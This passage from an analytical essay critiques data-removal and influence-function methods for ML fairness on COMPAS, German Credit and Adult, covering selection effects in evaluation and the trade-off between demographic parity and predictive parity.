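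In both experiments, however, the researchers had introduced the errors themselves. In ordinary data, a correct record can score high because it strengthens an accurate pattern that happens to favour one group. For example, nothing suggests that the records of the older German Credit customers who had repaid their loans are wrong. The original model had also correctly classified 519 of the 598 COMPAS points that influence functions marked as harmful. A correctly classified point can still have a wrong label, but one would expect wrong labels to show up mostly as misclassifications.

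Faulty records can also score low. If hundreds of records share the same mistake, deleting any one of them changes little. The household incomes in Adult are a mistake of this kind, and an analyst is more likely to find it by looking at groups of records that fit a description than at a list of single points.

Pradhan and colleagues reasonably reply that their sets may contain errors and therefore need attention. In that case the scores only determine the order in which a person examines the records, and checking a correct one takes someone at the bank a few minutes. This reply doesn't apply to methods that delete or reweight hundreds of records without anyone reading them. The argument for those methods has to be that the resulting model is fairer, whatever the quality of the records.

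That defence requires a fair test, because a search can fit the evaluation set as closely as training fits the training data. Suppose 13,625 candidate sets had no real effect, and the measured change in the gap had a standard error of 0.01. If the errors were independent, the best set would appear to narrow the gap by about 0.04. Real candidate sets overlap, so the apparent narrowing would be somewhat smaller. Measuring the gap on a second evaluation set removes this effect. Sattigeri and colleagues and Bhatt and colleagues both measured gaps on data they had not used to choose the points, and the gaps still fell. Selection alone therefore can't explain their results, though it may explain part of Gopher's 55.2%.

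A model that is fairer by one measure may be less fair by another. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an older method that reweights people by group and label reduced a network's demographic parity gap on COMPAS from 0.160 to 0.037, while the gap in error rates rose from 0.019 to 0.059.

Yang and colleagues reply that IFFair narrowed all four of their gaps without such conflicts. But none of the four is predictive parity, where Chouldechova's formula predicts a conflict when base rates differ. In ProPublica's data, the base rates are 51% and 39%. If removing points gave both groups a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.3, two of the four gaps, equal opportunity and equalized odds, would close, and a third, demographic parity, would be about 0.04. The predictive parity gap would be 0.11, roughly three times the original tool's 0.038. Once the analyst has retrained the model,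 measuring this gap as well takes no further training.
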